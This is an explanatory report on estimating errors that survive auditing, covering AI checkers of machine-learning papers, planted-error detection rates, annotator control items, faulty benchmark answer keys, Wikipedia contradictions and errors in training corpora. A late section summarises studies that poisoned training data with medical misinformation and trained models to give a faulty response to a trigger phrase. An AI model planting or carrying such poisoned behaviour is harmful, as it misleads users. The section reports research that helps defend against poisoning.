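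The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations, and text that contradicts a table. One GPT-5 pass listed possible mistakes, and a second removed those it classified as false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

| Venue | Papers | Reports per paper | First period | 2025 | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
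|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

To measure precision, the researchers randomly chose 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, and examined all 316 reports on those papers. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The false alarms typically came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text, such as a lost square root sign.

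To measure the checker's detection rate, the researchers made three copies of each of five papers that team members had co-written. They planted six mistakes in each copy, 90 in total, and ran the checker three times on each copy. It caught an average of 60.0% of the planted mistakes.

Applying both rates gives 4.66 × 0.832/0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. Across the 2,500 papers, that is about 16,000 mistakes, of which the checker found about 9,700. If the 90 planted mistakes were independent tests, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be 0.50 to 0.70, which gives 5.6 to 7.8 mistakes per paper. The uncertainty is larger than this, because all 90 were in copies of the same five papers and the repeat runs added no new mistakes.

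Bianchi and colleagues call their counts conservative because the checker misses some mistakes, but the counts are conservative only if the checker's precision is higher than its detection rate. If it caught 90% of natural mistakes, the true average would be about 4.3, slightly below the published 4.66.

The detection rate varied only moderately by category. The checker caught 66.7% of planted mistakes in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in ordinary text and 53.8% in cross-references. Estimating each category separately, assuming the same precision for all, gives 6.3 mistakes per paper instead of 6.5. But these categories record where a mistake appears, so each one may still contain both mistakes that are easy to catch and mistakes that are hard to catch.

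The precision figure is uncertain, partly because the researchers checked reports only from the roughly 27% of papers that had a potentially substantive one. If 60% of the reports on the other papers were real, the average would fall from 6.5 to about 5.2. The researchers were also judging their own tool. An outside expert who didn't know which reports came from the checker would be a better judge.

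#### What counted as substantive

Bianchi and colleagues called a mistake potentially substantive if it could change some of a paper's results, alter their interpretation, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. In one paper, an invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. In another, the text gave 500 optimisation steps and a table gave 1,000. Both the checker and the human expert considered this discrepancy minor.

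Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker labelled 76 as substantive and the experts 86; both labelled 62 as substantive. The experts considered 24 of the 187 mistakes that the checker had labelled minor, about one in eight, to be substantive. If the same rate holds in papers where the checker labelled every mistake minor, many of those papers contain a substantive mistake. The percentages by venue could then be well below the true figures, although false alarms inflate them. The experts also disagreed among themselves about what was substantive, and the researchers advise caution with the exact counts.

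#### Whether mistakes have become more common

The checker's reports per NeurIPS paper rose by 55% between 2021 and 2025. Part of the rise may come from longer files, because NeurIPS did not require authors to put appendices in the main PDF until 2024–2025. The researchers therefore reran the checker on only the first ten pages of each paper, and the number of reports still rose over the period.

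Nobody measured either rate separately for each year. Better detection could explain the whole rise only if the checker caught, say, 47% of the mistakes in papers from 2021 and 73% in those from 2025. That seems unlikely, but a smaller change in detection combined with more false alarms could explain part of the rise.

We also can't assume that peer reviewers missed all of these mistakes. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, points out that the public copy of an accepted ICLR paper is the final version, not the one that reviewers read. Authors may have introduced some mistakes while revising, or left in mistakes that a reviewer had flagged. The estimate of 6.5 is therefore for mistakes that remained after the whole publication process.

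### Tests with more systems

Bianchi and colleagues tested one checker. In 2026, other researchers compared many systems on the same planted errors.

Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. AI models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting necessary information. Individual systems then caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding two commercial review tools raised this to 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

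These results give a detection rate but no precision. The best system, GPT-5.5, made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were correct. The original papers surely had errors of their own, so some of those comments were probably correct. Without knowing how many, an editor can't use them to estimate the number of natural errors in the papers.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* also measured false alarms. The researchers used 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They made one unaltered copy of each paper and three altered copies with four errors each. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as contradictions between sections, and had three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant. There were 357 errors rather than 360 because one paper had too little mathematics for the full set.

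The table shows results for some of the twelve systems. Skepthical is the researchers' own reviewer, which combines several models and looks up cited papers. Claude Code is a programming assistant that can run calculations. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one was 978 lines of instructions.

| System | Detection, astrophysics | Detection, machine learning | False alarms, astrophysics | False alarms, machine learning |
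|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of a system's reports on unaltered papers that were clearly false. Some reports were too ambiguous to classify and others were set aside beforehand as too tentative, so a rate of 2.8% doesn't mean that precision was 97.2%. AI models made most of these judgements, and they agreed with each other much less about false alarms than about detections. In the only human check, which covered detections in one paper, the person agreed with the AI judges in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the judges had counted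 a detection that the person rejected.

Reports about mathematics were the least reliable. Among those from the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of reports on general matters. The experts' sample should therefore include enough reports of each kind to estimate precision separately for each.

More severe errors were not always easier to detect. Across the systems that caught more than a handful of errors, the detection rate for citation errors in astrophysics rose from 8.7% for subtle errors to 24.3% for blatant ones. But systems found subtle general errors more often than those of middle severity. The subtle errors included trivial but easily seen mistakes such as typos and repeated words, while those of middle severity included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results.

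Changing the prompt can change both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 had a detection rate of 68.9% and a false-alarm rate of 17.1% with a 471-word prompt, compared with 61.3% and 3.4% with the long prompt. An editor who measures precision with one prompt and detection with another will get a total that isn't valid for either, so the model and prompt have to stay the same through all three steps.

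### Why detection rates differ so much

Other tests have produced much lower detection rates. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to insert 713 errors into machine-learning papers, each meant to undermine one of the paper's main claims. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could point to up to ten passages and 19.2% when it could point to up to three. Bianchi and colleagues' checker, which used the same model, caught 60.0% in its own test.

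The way the errors were selected explains much of the gap. Xi and colleagues asked the model that had written each error to find it again, and discarded the error if it succeeded. This step alone removed 53% of the remaining errors written by GPT-5. The filtering makes the test good for comparing models, but it deliberately lowers the detection rate. Using 39.1% as the detection rate for the published AI papers would raise the estimate from 6.5 mistakes per paper to almost ten, but there is no evidence that natural mistakes are as hard to find as the ones that survived this filter.

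Alharbi found even lower detection rates, using 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to check numbers, figures and references against each other. Alharbi had kept the contradicting evidence in each paper and checked that a reviewer could detect the errors.

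Giving the models the papers' figures made them catch fewer errors, even though some errors were in the descriptions of those figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. When asked for an ordinary review, neither model caught any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend. A checker that accepts files containing images may therefore still be useless for checking the images, so the editor should plant some errors that a checker can find only by looking at the figures.

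The share of errors an AI reviewer reports also depends on whether it is asked to write a review or to list errors, since a review can reasonably leave out small ones. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, found that their review-writing system named 27% of planted logical errors in its final reviews, and the best competing system named 21%. By contrast, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, and its best system caught 71.6%, according to Litvak.

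A checker's prior knowledge can also affect how many errors it catches. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, three models using the long prompt caught 16.7% of citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. More of the machine-learning errors were detectable without opening the cited paper, but this explained only about a quarter of the difference. The models also seemed to have more knowledge of machine learning. The catch rate of Skepthical, which opened the cited papers, differed little between fields.

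These studies don't give a single detection rate that an editor could use. The 12.1% comes from weaker models writing ordinary reviews, and the 81.1% from a stronger model with detailed instructions on what to check. The editor has to measure the rate for the briefings, the chosen checker and the errors that matter.

### Whether planted errors give the right rate

Like any seeding estimate, the correction depends on how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones. Teo and colleagues' system caught at most 26% of the real mistakes in withdrawn papers, far below its detection rate for planted contradictions about a paper's main claim. If the detection rate for published AI papers were also 26%, not 60%, the estimate would be about 15 mistakes per paper instead of 6.5.

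Planted errors may be especially easy for a model to find if a model also wrote them. The writing model might produce the kinds of contradiction that models are good at spotting, or leave awkward wording that gives the change away. FLAWS can't show whether this happens. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini wrote and only 30.9% of its own, but Xi and colleagues had already removed the errors that each model could recognise. Other models also did worse on GPT-5's errors, which suggests that this set was harder.

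The checker's training data may also include the original papers. Bianchi and colleagues planted mistakes in papers published well before GPT-5 came out, so the model could have memorized the correct versions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* avoided this problem by using papers newer than the models' training data. The editor's briefings also avoid it because they are unpublished.

Like a second auditor, the checker is left with the natural errors that human reviewers missed, which are probably harder to catch than newly planted ones.

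Suppose the editor plants 100 errors in the briefings before the human review, and the reviewers catch 50. The checker then reads the altered copies without the reviewers' corrections, and catches 40 of the 50 errors that the reviewers caught but only 25 of the 50 that they missed. The natural errors being estimated are all ones that reviewers missed, so the correct detection rate is 50%, and 400 confirmed natural errors imply a total of 800. The checker's overall rate of 65% would give only 615. The editor should therefore plant errors before people review the briefings, and measure the checker's rate only on those that the reviewers missed. Nobody can do this for papers that journals have already published.

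### When every system misses the same errors

Running several systems finds more errors, but it doesn't show when all of them have been found. Litvak's results include two commercial tools and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the two tools and the best model from each developer missed errors independently, at their individual rates, all five would miss only about two errors in 100. They actually missed at least the seven that no system caught. The systems seem to share a weakness in detecting omissions.

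The systems' reports alone would give no sign of those seven errors. As Litvak added systems, the number of planted errors found rose quickly and then levelled off at 93. With natural errors, it would be easy to mistake the same levelling off for a sign that every error had been found. Running the same model three times found no more errors than running it once. More systems also produce more false alarms, so the editor would need to measure the precision of their combined reports.

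Capture-recapture, which estimates missed errors from the overlap between reviewers, can still undercount them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found a correlation of only 0.27 between the errors caught by Skepthical and by Claude Code with the long prompt. But that correlation and their detection rates imply that both missed about 31 of the 177 astrophysics errors, while the overlap formula would give about nine. The correlation was close to zero for citations and numbers, so an overlap estimate would be more accurate there.

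Litvak suggests estimating each type of error separately, but concludes that this probably won't work yet because the method fails for types that no system can catch. His test was also far too small for this method, with 100 errors spread over 62 categories, or fewer than two per category on average.

### What confirmed errors establish

The errors that experts confirm give a lower bound that doesn't depend on the estimated detection rate. If the experts judged correctly, the 60 papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked contain at least 263 mistakes, however many the checker missed and whether or not the planted mistakes resembled the real ones. That is an average of more than four per paper, but the researchers chose papers that were likely to have mistakes, so the average is a poor guide to published papers in general.

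The editor can also get a lower bound on the number of errors in all the briefings by having experts check a random sample of the reports. If the experts confirm 80 out of 100, the 95% interval for the checker's precision runs from 0.71 to 0.87. At the lower end, 500 reports contain about 355 real errors. That may be enough to justify another round of review, even if the estimate of 667 is badly wrong.

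If the checker reports almost nothing, the lower bound is close to zero and of little use, because the briefings could still contain many omissions that the checker can't detect. The editor would then need a second audit that includes listing what the briefings should have contained.

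## Estimating the errors left in training corpora and test sets

An AI model learns from a training corpus, and developers then measure it on a test set, or benchmark, which is a collection of questions with an answer key. Developers can't check either one completely. The model may learn something false from an error in the corpus, and an error in the answer key may cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, which makes the model look worse than it is.

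The best way to estimate the errors left in a corpus or test set depends on who has already looked for them. Paid annotators label many training examples one by one, and experts check each question in most serious test sets, but nobody checks web text as a whole before it goes into a corpus.

### Control items for annotators

Suppose a company pays an annotator to mark which of 10,000 online comments make a false medical claim, so that a model can learn to recognise such claims. The company mixes in 200 *control items*, comments that experts have already labelled. The annotator doesn't know which comments these are.

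Of the 200 controls, 50 contain a false claim, and the annotator misses ten of them, a miss rate of 20%. The other 150 are harmless, and the annotator wrongly marks three, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Among the 10,000 real comments, the annotator marks 590, or 5.9%. The correction for an imperfect auditor works here too:

(5.9% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 5%.

About 500 of the comments therefore contain false claims. The annotator found 400 of these, missed 100, and wrongly marked 190 harmless comments, which makes 290 wrong labels.

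The company needs to keep separate error rates for comments that contain false claims and comments that don't. The annotator got 13 of the 200 controls wrong, or 6.5%, but applying that combined rate to the real comments gives 650 wrong labels, which is more than twice too many. A quarter of the controls contained false claims, compared with only a twentieth of the real comments. The company also needs plenty of controls that contain false claims. With only 50, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 11% to 33%, so the number of missed claims could be from about 50 to 200.

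Companies often have three annotators label each item and take the majority verdict. If each gets 8% of labels wrong and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 1.8% of the time. If half of the items are easy, with a 1% error rate, and half are hard, with a 15% error rate, the average is still 8%, but the majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. The company can estimate the majority's error rate without assuming independence by giving all three annotators the same controls and scoring their majority verdict.

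#### When annotators recognise the controls

Experts have to label every control in advance, so a company may reuse a small stock of them. Someone who labels comments for months will see the same controls again, and annotators can warn each other about them. If an annotator gets 20% of ordinary labels wrong but recognises 60% of the controls and answers those correctly, the measured error rate is only 8%. Doing much better on old controls than on new ones is a sign that an annotator recognises the old ones.

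Even unrecognised controls can make annotators seem more accurate than they are, because experts tend to choose items that they agree about, which are probably easier than average. A company can check for this by having experts relabel a random sample of finished work. Annotators can't recognise these items as controls, because the company chooses them after the work is done.

Qualification tests have the same weaknesses, and candidates know that they are being tested. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) asked candidates to label ten facts that the researchers had already labelled, then hired the best 17 as annotators. This is a reasonable way to reject careless people, but it gives little information about how many wrong labels the hired annotators will produce, because even a candidate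 who gets all ten right could have an error rate as high as 26%.

Annotators may also hand the work to an AI. Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of the online workers on one summarising task had used a language model. If three annotators consult the same model, they will share its mistakes, which a majority vote won't remove.

### Searching for wrong labels with a model

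In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published *confident learning*, a method of looking for wrong labels without control items. A model trains on part of the labelled data and predicts the labels of the rest, so no item's own label affects its prediction. For each label, the method then calculates the model's average confidence in that label on the items that carry it. If a picture is labelled "dog" but the model's confidence that it shows a fox is above its average for pictures labelled "fox", the method counts the picture as a probable fox mislabelled as a dog. The counts for each pair of labels show how often annotators seem to confuse one with the other.

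Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller applied the method to ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Online workers confirmed an average of 51% of the suspected errors. The confirmed errors made up at least 3.3% of the labels on average, and nearly 6% in a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. These figures are lower bounds because the workers checked only the labels the method flagged. The method can also miss consistent errors. If annotators consistently label foxes as dogs, the model will learn to do the same and the method will not flag those labels.

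Confident learning needs a fixed list of labels, but many newer test sets for language models don't have one. Their answers may be formulas or working programs, and the questions themselves may be ambiguous. Even for multiple-choice tests, researchers have gone back to checking by hand. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. They took 100 questions from each subject regardless of its size, so calculating an error rate for the whole exam from such a sample requires weighting each subject by its number of questions.

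### Auditing the questions that models fail

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the keys in a test set are wrong, and models always lose the point on those questions. A model that correctly answers 60% of the remaining questions will miss about 42% of the whole test, and wrong keys will cause roughly a tenth of those misses. If it correctly answers 99% of the remaining questions, it will miss only about 5% of the test, but wrong keys will cause about four fifths of the misses.

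Checking the questions that good models fail is therefore an efficient way to find errors, but the error rate among those questions badly overstates the rate for the whole test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems. In each, a model must fix a fault in an existing program, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI created the set in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three working independently on each, and OpenAI kept those that seemed sound.

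For the audit, OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way and so rejected other correct ones. One problem required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining seven had other faults.

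The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a lower bound because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If 5% of those are faulty, the total is about 100, or 20% of the set. If 20% are faulty, the total is about 154, or 31%. Auditing a random 60 of the 362 would greatly narrow this range. If the engineers found no faults in the 60, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the fault rate among the 362 at about 5%.

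The 362 problems that o3 could solve may still be flawed. Tests can be too lenient and accept wrong solutions, and an audit of failures isn't designed to find such tests. A model may also pass an unfair test because it saw the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included details from the program's published release notes.

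The audit also gives an upper bound on the share of faulty problems the original reviewers caught. Even if all 1,199 problems they discarded were faulty, they let through at least 82 more, so they caught at most 94%. The true rate is probably lower, since some discarded problems may have been sound and the 362 may include more faulty ones. Even a 94% detection rate would have left a sixth of the final set faulty, because so much of the original set was faulty.

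The 2024 reviewers may have missed these faults because it is hard to read a test and imagine every correct solution it would reject. When a model attempts a problem 64 times, an engineer can see which correct solutions the test rejected.

### Why FrontierMath's error estimate was too low

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. When Epoch released the set, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, meaning a fatally ambiguous question or a mistake in the answer key or grading program. As of October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives both figures and uses 10% as a conservative estimate of the error rate.

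In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revised version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The hardest problems, known as Tier 4, were no more likely to have errors than the rest. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of those 50 (38%), compared with 128 of the other 300 (43%).

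Differences in which errors were counted may explain some of the gap between 7% and 42%, but they can't be the main explanation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical", and the original estimate may not have included the smallest ones. But in a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, Epoch said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, nearly five times 7%, and that it believed most of the flags were valid.

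Bad luck in sampling is also an unlikely explanation. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect check of 30 random problems would typically find ten. The chance of finding two or fewer would be below one in a thousand. So the checks behind the original estimate probably missed most of the errors. If those checks would have reported a 7% error rate where the true rate was a third, they caught only about one error in five.

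The 2% figure had a simpler problem. It counted only errors that somebody had already noticed, and people found these one at a time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records several from January 2026. On one problem, five model versions had received no credit for a correct answer because of a fault in the grading program. On a public sample problem, the question was wrong, and several models had correctly answered it as written.

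The errors probably became easier to find as models improved. In October 2025, the best score on a single run was 29%, so when a model disagreed with the answer key, the model was usually wrong. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was scoring 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, which made its disagreements with the key worth checking.

The errors may also have made the models look more limited than they were. In the October article, Epoch AI reported that no model had solved 125 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 on any attempt, and guessed that the share solved would level off below 70% if the same models kept trying. Errors later turned up in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. The counts don't show how far the two groups overlap, but a problem with a wrong answer key would look unsolved even if a model answered it correctly. All scores rose after the revision, while the model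 rankings stayed similar.

The 42% covers the whole set, so it is a much better estimate of the set's error rate than the 59.4% is for SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how the choice of questions affects what we can conclude from each audit.

| Test set | Questions checked | Faulty among those checked | Estimate for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 100 from each subject | 57% in virology, much lower in most others | about 6.5% |
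| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that a model often failed | 59.4% | at least 16.4% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 42% | at least 42% |

The revised FrontierMath may still contain errors, and planting known errors could help estimate how many. Epoch could put wrong answers into private copies of some corrected problems and repeat the review. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors, the 147 errors found originally would suggest a total of about 184. That would leave about 37 faulty problems among the 338 in the new version, or 11%. Natural errors may be harder to catch than altered answers, so the true number could be higher.

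### What a snapshot of the web contains

A copy of a live website contains the false claims standing that day, and their number is again the number added per day times their average lifetime. If people add 100 a day, and editors remove half of them after 0.2 days (about five hours) and the other half after 400 days, a typical copy contains

50 × 0.2 + 50 × 400 = 10 + 20,000 = 20,010

false claims.

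A researcher who planted false claims on this site for two days would correctly find that editors catch half of them. But the researcher would learn only that the other half last longer than two days, which implies a total of at least 110. The result would be the same whether the slow half lasted a week or ten years. Faster patrolling wouldn't help much either, because removing the fast half twice as quickly would reduce the total by only five, while removing the slow half twice as quickly would reduce it by 10,000.

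Long-lived claims are also repeated if a developer combines copies of the same site from different months. A claim that stands for 400 days will appear in about 13 monthly copies, while one that lasts five hours will probably appear in none.

Flagging a claim may not keep it out of a corpus either. Bayer, in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, quotes researchers who found that developers typically strip out Wikipedia's maintenance tags when they prepare its text for training. The model is then trained on an article that contradicts itself, without the warning that readers of the live page see. A survival study that counts a false claim as removed once it is flagged would underestimate how many reach a model.

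### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Nobody can check all of Wikipedia, so Semnani and colleagues used a random sample to estimate the rate of one kind of error, facts that contradict something else in Wikipedia. They used a copy of the English edition from 1 November 2024.

Researchers drew 700 facts at random from Wikipedia, each a short statement that can be checked on its own. An AI system called CLAIRE searched the rest of Wikipedia for passages that might contradict each fact. It could look up unfamiliar terms and work out whether two people with the same name were the same person. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, were contradicted (99% interval 1.6% to 5.0%). Across all of English Wikipedia, that interval corresponds to about 38 million to 122 million contradictory facts.

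For example, the article on Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague, the architect Lúcio Costa, was 29 in 1936, but Costa's article gave his year of birth as 1902, which would make him 34. In a larger collection of contradictions that the researchers built with CLAIRE's help, more than half involved numbers, and nearly a quarter were off by one.

Semnani and colleagues describe the result as "at least 3.3%", since CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions. But 3.3% could be too high by chance, so the bottom of the interval, 1.6%, is a more careful lower bound.

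The next step would be to divide by CLAIRE's detection rate, but the study doesn't provide a suitable one. The published scores on half of the larger collection imply that CLAIRE caught about 86% of the contradictions, which would raise the estimate only to 3.8%. However, CLAIRE also wrongly flagged about 42% of the consistent facts in that test, compared with 21 of 677, or 3%, in the random sample. The facts or CLAIRE's settings must have differed too much for the 86% to apply to the random sample. The annotators also relied on evidence CLAIRE had found. If it failed to find the contradicting passage, they would probably have labelled the fact as consistent, and the test would not have counted a miss.

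The researchers could get a better rate by planting contradictions in a private copy of Wikipedia. They would need to vary how hard the contradicting passage is to find, because people seem to struggle with finding it. In a separate experiment, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found an average of 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than without it.

The share of false facts in Wikipedia could be lower or higher than 3.3%, because that figure measures contradictions rather than false statements. If two articles disagree about Costa's age, both statements count as contradictory, but one may be true. The figure also leaves out false statements that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts. CLAIRE would probably have missed most of the fibs that Magnus planted about philosophers' private lives.

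Errors in Wikipedia also get into test sets built from it. FEVEROUS is a set of claims that researchers labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. For example, one article said a French nobleman received a title in 1515, while another said the title was created 23 years earlier. A model that found the second article could reject the claim and be marked wrong. Bayer noted that the contradiction was still in Wikipedia, although FEVEROUS dates from 2021.

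### From one source to a whole corpus

An error rate for Wikipedia doesn't apply to forums, news sites or shops, so a developer who wants to estimate the number of errors in a corpus has to sample each kind of source separately. Even within Wikipedia, CLAIRE flagged potential contradictions more often in history (17.7%) than in mathematics (5.6%). Because these are only potential contradictions, the figures are better for ranking subjects than for counting errors.

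The developer also needs to know what happens to each source before and during training. Software usually removes pages that look like spam or badly written text. The training process then draws more heavily on some sources than others. The number of times a model reads a false claim from a given source is roughly

pages × false claims per page × share left after filtering × times each page is read.

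The table applies this to an invented corpus.

| | Encyclopedia | Other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 1 million | 100 million |
| False claims per page | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of these claims left after filtering | 100% | 10% |
| Average times the model reads each remaining page | 3 | 0.5 |
| False claims read, counting repeats | 1.5 million | 10 million |

The encyclopedia contains one in every 400 of the corpus's false claims before filtering, but supplies more than one in eight of the false claims used in training. An audit of the raw web pages would therefore poorly represent the training data.

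Training can repeat some sources far more often than others. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reports that training used the model's copy of Wikipedia an average of 3.4 times, but its filtered web pages only 0.44 times. An error in Wikipedia was therefore used nearly eight times as often as an error on a typical web page. Many developers no longer publish these figures.

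The developer has to check errors to measure the share of them left after filtering, because it may differ from the share of pages left. Filters that remove clumsy writing could leave most of the well-written falsehoods in place. The simplest solution is to take the audit sample after filtering, sampling text in the proportions used for training. The developer then doesn't need to estimate each factor separately.

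Duplicates are harder to handle. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a widely used web corpus. If a sentence like that contained a false claim, the corpus would have one error or more than 60,000, depending on whether each copy counts. The developer should report both numbers. The number of distinct errors shows how much work it would take to correct them, while the number of copies is a better guide to what the model might learn. Software can remove exact copies fairly easily, but it may miss the same false claim in different words.

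### Errors that a model learns

A model reproduces only some of the false claims in its training data. The data may contain the true version many more times, or the model may retain little of the claim. To find out how many errors get through, researchers can plant false claims in a private copy of a corpus, train a model on it, and check how many of those claims appear in the model's outputs.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced a small part of a popular training corpus with medical misinformation and compared the resulting models with models trained on the original text. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the corpus made a model more likely to give harmful medical answers.

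The altered models did as well as the others on the standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have noticed nothing wrong. But Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships. The F1 score they report, which combines detection rate and precision, implies that about 80% of what they flagged was harmful.

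Natural errors at the same 0.001% rate would not necessarily do as much damage. The researchers concentrated the misinformation on a few medical topics, where it made up a much larger share of the relevant text than of the whole corpus. Natural errors spread over thousands of topics would mostly appear alongside far more true statements about each one.

Errors' share of the corpus may be the wrong measure of their harm. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes to give a particular faulty response to a trigger phrase. The number of altered documents needed stayed about the same as the amount of training text grew. They didn't plant false facts, so ordinary misinformation may behave differently. But the result is a good reason to doubt that errors become harmless just because the corpus is large.

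#### Why a survival rate isn't enough

For a model to repeat a false claim from a website, the claim has to still be there when somebody copies the site, get through the filters, and appear often enough for the model to learn it. A user then has to ask a question that brings it out. So if a study finds that 64% of planted false claims on a website survive for two days, it doesn't follow that a model will repeat 64% of the site's false claims.

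Multiplying the average rates for these steps doesn't solve the problem, because the same claims may do well at one step and badly at another. Imagine 100 false claims, of which 90 are obscure and ten concern popular subjects. An obscure claim has a 60% chance of lasting until the copy, but the model has only a 1% chance of learning it. A popular claim has a 10% chance of lasting, but if it does, other sites repeat it and the model has a 50% chance of learning it. The model will learn about one claim on average:

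90 × 0.6 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.04.

The 100 claims have an average survival rate of 55% and an average 5.9% chance of being learned. Multiplying 100 by these two averages gives 3.2 claims, about three times the correct number. If the popular claims lasted longest instead, the same calculation would give too few.

Testing the model directly is more reliable. A researcher can take 200 false claims that were in the corpus and ask the model about each one in several ways. The test also needs 200 similar false claims that were not in the corpus, because models can produce false claims that were absent from their training text. If the model's answers include 12 claims from the first group and four from the second, the training text probably accounts for about eight of the 12. The resulting rate applies to those claims and questions, and different questions could bring out other false claims.

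The result can also change after training, because many AI systems search the web before they answer. A system may repeat a false claim that somebody added that morning, or find a correction and answer correctly. For such a system, the false claims online when the question is asked matter as well as those in the corpus.
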